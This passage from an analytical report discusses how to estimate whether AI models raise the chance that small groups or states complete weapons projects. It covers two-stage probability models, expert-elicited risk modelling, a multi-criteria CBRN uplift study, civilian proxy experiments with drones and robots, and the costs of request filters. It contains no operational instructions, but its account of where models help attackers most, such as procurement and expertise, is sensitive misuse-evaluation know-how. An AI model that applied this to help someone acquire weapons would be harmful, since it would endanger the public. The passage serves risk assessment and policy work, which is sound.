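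AI may also help buyers less than these examples suggest. When a component is scarce worldwide, a model that helps one buyer find it may leave another without it. The AI industry also competes for some of the same equipment. An executive at a company that makes unmanned ships told Steckler that shipbuilders need the same engines that are used in generators for AI data centres, and compete for the same production lines. Governments can also use AI to look for suspicious purchases, as Bajema and Zarka recommend, so they may become better at stopping buyers even if models help those buyers find goods.

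AI probably eases some material limits a little, because purchasing involves a lot of paperwork, which models handle well. A large effect is possible, but no published case shows one.

### What researchers would have to measure

Three quantities would show whether material limits are changing: the time it takes to obtain parts, the share of production that is usable, and the number of physical tests that a design needs. Researchers could measure all three in ordinary civilian companies, with and without AI.

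For parts, a maker of civilian drones could randomly assign half its orders to buyers who use a model and half to buyers who don't. Researchers should measure the time until a working part arrives, not until the buyer finds a supplier or receives a quotation. They would also have to count orders that never arrive, or a model that found fast but unreliable suppliers would look better than it was.

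Yield is the share of production that is usable. If a factory raises its yield from 60% to 75%, it gets 25% more good parts from the same material. Yields usually rise anyway as workers gain experience, so comparing a production line before and after it adopts AI would credit the AI with some of that ordinary learning. It would be fairer to compare two similar lines running at the same time, one with AI and one without.

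Comparing how many tests teams need requires a fixed standard for passing. A team with AI might need nine test flights where a similar team without it needs twelve. If each flight takes two months to prepare, that saves half a year. But a team can also reduce the number by accepting a less reliable design, so somebody outside the team should decide when the design has passed.

Civilian results would carry over only partly to weapons programmes. A lawful company can buy from any willing supplier, but a buyer under sanctions can't, so the same model might help the two by very different amounts. For sanctioned buyers, the most useful record would match what the buyer asked a model to find with what customs officers or investigators later found in the buyer's equipment. Anthropic has a record of what the Moscow design bureau asked for, but has published nothing about what was later found in the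 bureau's equipment.

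## Estimating real uplift from partial evidence

Nobody has measured uplift across an entire weapons project, so evaluators have to estimate it by combining simulator scores, trials with novices, records of misuse and expert opinion. One method is to divide the project into stages, use the relevant evidence to estimate the probability of completing each stage, and multiply the probabilities.

### Expertise and physical work

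The simplest version has two stages. Let *e* be the probability that an actor has the expertise a project needs, whether from its own people or from a model. Let *m* be the probability that the actor completes the physical work, given that it has the expertise. Then

P(success) = *e* × *m*.

The second probability has to be conditional on the first because expertise and equipment tend to go together. Engineers, for example, are more likely than other people to own a workshop. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 groups have the expertise, 20 have the workshop and parts, and 15 have both. Then *m* is 15/50, or 0.3. Multiplying the overall shares, 5% and 2%, would wrongly imply that only one group has both.

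The invented small group and state that illustrated differences and ratios earlier could have reached their success rates like this:

| Invented actor | Expertise (*e*) | Physical work, given expertise (*m*) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group without AI | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.1% |
| Small group with AI | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1% |
| State without AI | 0.9 | 0.6 | 54% |
| State with AI | 0.95 | 0.6 | 57% |

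If AI leaves *m* unchanged, the gain in percentage points is *m* times the increase in *e*. For the small group this is 0.02 × 0.45, or 0.9 points. If the group's *m* were 0.2, the same increase in expertise would add 9 points, three times the state's gain. The ratio is ten in both cases because *m* cancels out.

A simulated software test provides evidence about *e* but not *m*. The evidence about *e* is indirect, because the test measures the model's performance and not that of a group using it. Suppose the evaluator thinks AI raises the group's *e* to somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. With *m* at 0.02, the gain is between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points. If the evaluator instead knows that *e* rises to exactly 0.5, but can only place *m* between 0.002 and 0.2, the gain could be anywhere from 0.09 to 9 points, and further simulated tests would not narrow that range.

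The middle of such a wide range is also a poor guide to expected harm. If *m* is equally likely to be 0.002, 0.02 or 0.2, its average is 0.074 and the expected gain is 3.3 points, more than three times the gain at the middle value.

AI may also change *m*. A model that helps with wiring or finding suppliers would raise it. But the 5% of groups that had the expertise without AI probably include practised engineers, and groups that get it from a model may be worse at physical work. If *m* is 0.02 for the original 5% and 0.005 for the additional 45%, the success rate with AI is 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.45 × 0.005, or 0.325%. The gain is then about 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.9.

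### Where the numbers could come from

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) developed a fuller version of this calculation at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They estimate how many actors would try a given kind of attack, how often each would try, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a success would cause. They divide an attempt into steps and estimate the probability of success at each step, given success at the earlier ones.

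Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk without AI, mostly from historical rates and past cases. To estimate how AI changes that risk, they show experts a task from a standard test of AI models and ask how likely an attacker would be to complete a step with a model that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty and use the answers to draw a curve that converts a model's test score into a probability. Incident reports and trials with people could in principle supply the same information, but Murray and colleagues rely on automated tests because incident reports are scarce and trials are expensive and soon out of date.

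The curve is therefore still expert opinion, although it looks like a measurement. As a check, the researchers secretly falsified 3 of the 12 baseline probabilities they sent to one expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that he read them carefully, but not that the other nine were right. The method is also slow, since a single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

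The estimates can be wrong if the factors affect one another. An attacker's skill influences several steps, so the method can treat skill as a common cause. But Murray and colleagues assume that the number of attackers doesn't rise with the chance of success, though they acknowledge that it might. If the chance of success rose tenfold and twice as many small groups tried as a result, the expected number of successes would rise twentyfold.

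*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The best AI of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of them. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine, which weakens the result. The other estimates came from language models simulating experts, and one person checked them for implausible values.

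The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attacks, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which seems right. This kind of model is more useful for finding which unknown matters most. For the invented small group, that unknown is *m*, so an evaluator would learn more from studying workshops than from running another software test.

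### The Threshold Exceedance Framework

The Threshold Exceedance Framework, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026, turns the general wording of developers' thresholds into testable criteria. The first limits participants' education, as described earlier. The next two define the threat by requiring participants to plan several stages, such as acquiring materials, producing the weapon and deploying it, in a scenario serious enough to cause at least 100 casualties.

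The remaining criteria concern the model. It must produce material uplift, by the 10% rule described earlier, for both new and revised plans. Experts must rate at least 10% of the plans made with the model as expert-level. More than 70% of those plans must involve technical instruction from the model, which the researchers detect by keywords. The plans' average rated chance of success must exceed a figure based on how often past plots succeeded. The model exceeds the threshold only if it meets all of these criteria.

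The study had 527 participants, selected from more than 2,000 who registered. One group planned for six hours without the model, then returned for four hours to revise their plans with it. A second group planned only without the model and a third only with it. Sixty-seven experts rated the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

| Domain | Material uplift | AI-assisted plans rated expert-level | Rated chance of delivering the weapon or material | Chance required |
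|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

Only the radiological results met every criterion. Chemical plans reached expert level just as often, but under the rule, the model made no material difference to them. A model can therefore give expert-level instructions that are not much better than what people can produce with a search engine.

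The radiological result depends partly on the threshold the researchers chose. The required 7% comes from 3 successes in 42 past plots, and a rated chance of 23% would have failed the chemical and biological requirements. This criterion also doesn't measure uplift, because it compares AI-assisted plans with past plots rather than with the plans people made without AI. In the comparison of revised plans, nobody revised a plan without the model, so the gain includes whatever four more hours of work would have added anyway. The comparison of new plans doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to require both comparisons.

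The experts rated each stage assuming the earlier stages had succeeded, as the two-factor estimate requires. However, their ratings of the physical stages are still opinions about *m*.

The results don't apply to states because Gupta and colleagues excluded skilled people. One reason they gave was that skilled people's existing ability would inflate the measured effect, but that shouldn't happen in a controlled comparison, because the group without the model would include equally skilled people. Their better reason was that most developers' policies focus on whether a model newly enables people who couldn't otherwise pose a threat, which excludes experts. A similar test for states would need skilled teams working for months and a measure other than the quality of a written plan.

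### A sequence of harmless studies

Studies of civilian tasks could replace some of the guesses in these estimates. The first would estimate the change in *e* by comparing people with and without AI in the same simulator, on a harmless job such as landing a drone on a marked pad. It needs no laboratory, so it would probably cost less than the $1.9 million Active Site trial. Even that trial cost about as much as some automated biology tests, which METR puts at $0.4 million and $2.9 million.

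Researchers could then test the software from both groups on ordinary civilian drones. They should choose programs from the whole range of simulated scores, because flying only the best ones would reveal little about how scores relate to performance in real flights. Suppose 60% of programs written with AI pass in the simulator and half of those work on a real drone, while 20% of programs written without AI pass and 80% of those work. The gain from AI is threefold in the simulator but less than twofold in the air, where 30% of the AI programs and 16% of the others work. The main drawbacks of these tests are broken drones and the time required from people who can run them safely.

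Tests on real hardware can also show gains that a simulator would miss. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), described earlier, two teams had to get robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, a step that simulators usually handle already. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. This comparison may understate Claude's help, because the organisers gave the team without Claude a hint after a long struggle. It may also overstate that help, because everyone on that team normally used Claude every day and had suddenly lost access to it.

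A third study would repeat the work with beginners, hobbyists and professional engineers, randomly assigning access to AI within each skill level. It would show whether a result for novices also holds for freelancers and armed movements, whose skills fall between those of beginners and professionals. It would be much more expensive, because engineers cost more to hire and comparing skill levels takes many more participants.

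For a large programme, researchers would have to ask experts how much time AI would save on each piece of work. The accuracy of these estimates is a serious concern, because the result of the Active Site trial surprised most of the experts who had made forecasts, and the cyber experts disagreed most about quantities like time saved. Murray and colleagues have experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their answers, which should reduce careless mistakes but can't remove errors that all the experts share. The experts could also predict the results of the first three studies before seeing them, to help researchers judge how far to trust their other estimates.

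### Time, staff and output

A state programme that would probably succeed without AI could use it to finish earlier, employ fewer people or produce more. It may gain in one of these ways and not the others, so measuring only one can be misleading.

Suppose 12 engineers need 10 months to write a piece of software, or 120 person-months of work. With AI, 8 engineers finish it in 9 months, or 72 person-months. AI saved 10% of the time but 40% of the labour. All 12 engineers could instead have used AI to finish in as little as 6 months, if the work divided perfectly among them, or to complete about 1.7 projects of the same size in the full 120 person-months. Researchers should therefore record time, labour and output, and hold quality constant, for example by counting only software that passes a fixed test.

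The cyber study by Murray and colleagues similarly distinguishes between a higher chance of success per attack, more attacks, and the ability to reach better-defended targets. How AI helped varied by scenario, and neither weaker nor stronger attackers consistently benefited more. A study of states that measured only success per attack would miss the other two gains.

Completion time is a practical measure, but it is hard to compare when some people don't finish. On the four robot-dog tasks that both teams completed and the researchers later repeated, the team without Claude took 361 minutes and the team with it took 181. A fifth task took the team with Claude about 83 minutes, and the other team never finished it. Leaving that task out may discard the largest gain. It would be better to record that the team without Claude needed more than the time available, which statisticians call a censored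 observation.

These measurements also go out of date quickly. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, did the same four tasks in under 10 minutes on average, less than a year after the original experiment. A researcher only had to plug in a laptop, enter the first instructions and approve the model's actions. The speed-up over the original team without AI had grown from about 2 times to almost 38 times. But the model still couldn't retrieve the ball by itself, so the speed-up for the whole project can't be calculated.

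If a civilian company plans to give all its engineers AI, researchers could randomly choose which teams get it first. The teams still waiting would serve as a baseline, and none would go without the tool for long. Researchers would still have to adjust the results with the speed-up formula before applying them to a state's programme.

### Deciding before the uplift is known

Developers and governments can't wait for all of this evidence, but they can begin by asking how large the uplift would have to be to justify a restriction. Suppose 100 small groups each make one attempt a year, AI raises each group's chance of success by *g*, and a restriction would remove half of that gain. Suppose also that the restriction's yearly harm to legitimate users is as bad as one-fifth of a successful attack. The restriction would prevent 0.5 × 100 × *g* successes a year, so it is worthwhile if *g* is above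 0.2/50, or 0.4 percentage points.

The invented group's gain of 0.9 points is above that level, and so is the average of 3.3 points across the three values of *m*. Restriction is therefore reasonable in this example, even though the gain could be as low as 0.09 points. If the harm to legitimate users were as bad as two successful attacks, the break-even gain would be 4 points, and the average gain would be too small to justify restriction.

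The case for precaution is strongest when a mistake is hard to reverse, as with the release of an open-weight model. Safeguards also take time to build. The trial organiser who wrote for METR notes that recent filters for CBRN requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. The organiser therefore recommends deciding to start building safeguards well before a trial finds a danger, and deciding separately when they must work reliably. This is good advice, because building a filter early costs the developer some money but doesn't block anyone's work until the filter is used.

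Anthropic has gone further and switched on filters for weapons-related requests. It admits that the filters will make mistakes, because the same engineering has civilian uses, but argues that starting with imperfect filters and improving them is better than doing nothing about the risk. That argument is sound only if the mistakes do little enough harm, and Anthropic gave no figure for how many legitimate requests the filters block.

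A filter could block many legitimate requests. If one in 10,000 requests for help with flight software concerns a weapon, a filter that blocks 90% of those and 1% of the rest would block about 111 legitimate requests for every weapons request it blocks. Some of these would come from people working on crop sprayers or rescue drones. They might switch to an open-weight model, but so might the people the filter is meant to stop, and a state could also hire more engineers. Developers could block fewer legitimate requests by giving verified companies wider access and removing restrictions that turn out to prevent little misuse.

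Better evidence should change these decisions, but a single result seldom justifies a large change. For example, a trial might give AI to 77 small groups, about the number of people who had AI in the Active Site trial. If AI raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, there is still a 46% chance that no group succeeds. If AI makes no difference, that chance is 93%. Someone who considered these two possibilities equally likely before the trial should lower the probability of the tenfold gain from 50% to about 33% if no group succeeds.

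A high simulated score may be equally inconclusive. Suppose it has a 90% chance of occurring if the gain is real and a 60% chance if it isn't, because a model can write good software for groups that then fail at the physical work. The score alone would raise the probability of a real gain from 50% to 60%. Combined with the trial that had no successes, it would leave that probability at about 43%, if the two results are independent once we know whether the gain is real.

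A positive trial isn't decisive either. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the original ones.

A developer can guard against overreacting by deciding in advance which results would change its policy. In the example with a break-even gain of 0.4 points, a trial in which none of the 77 groups with AI succeeded would not justify lifting the restriction, because the 95% upper limit on the success rate would still be about 3.8%. About 600 groups would have to use AI without a single success to bring that limit down to 0.5%, the baseline plus the break-even gain.
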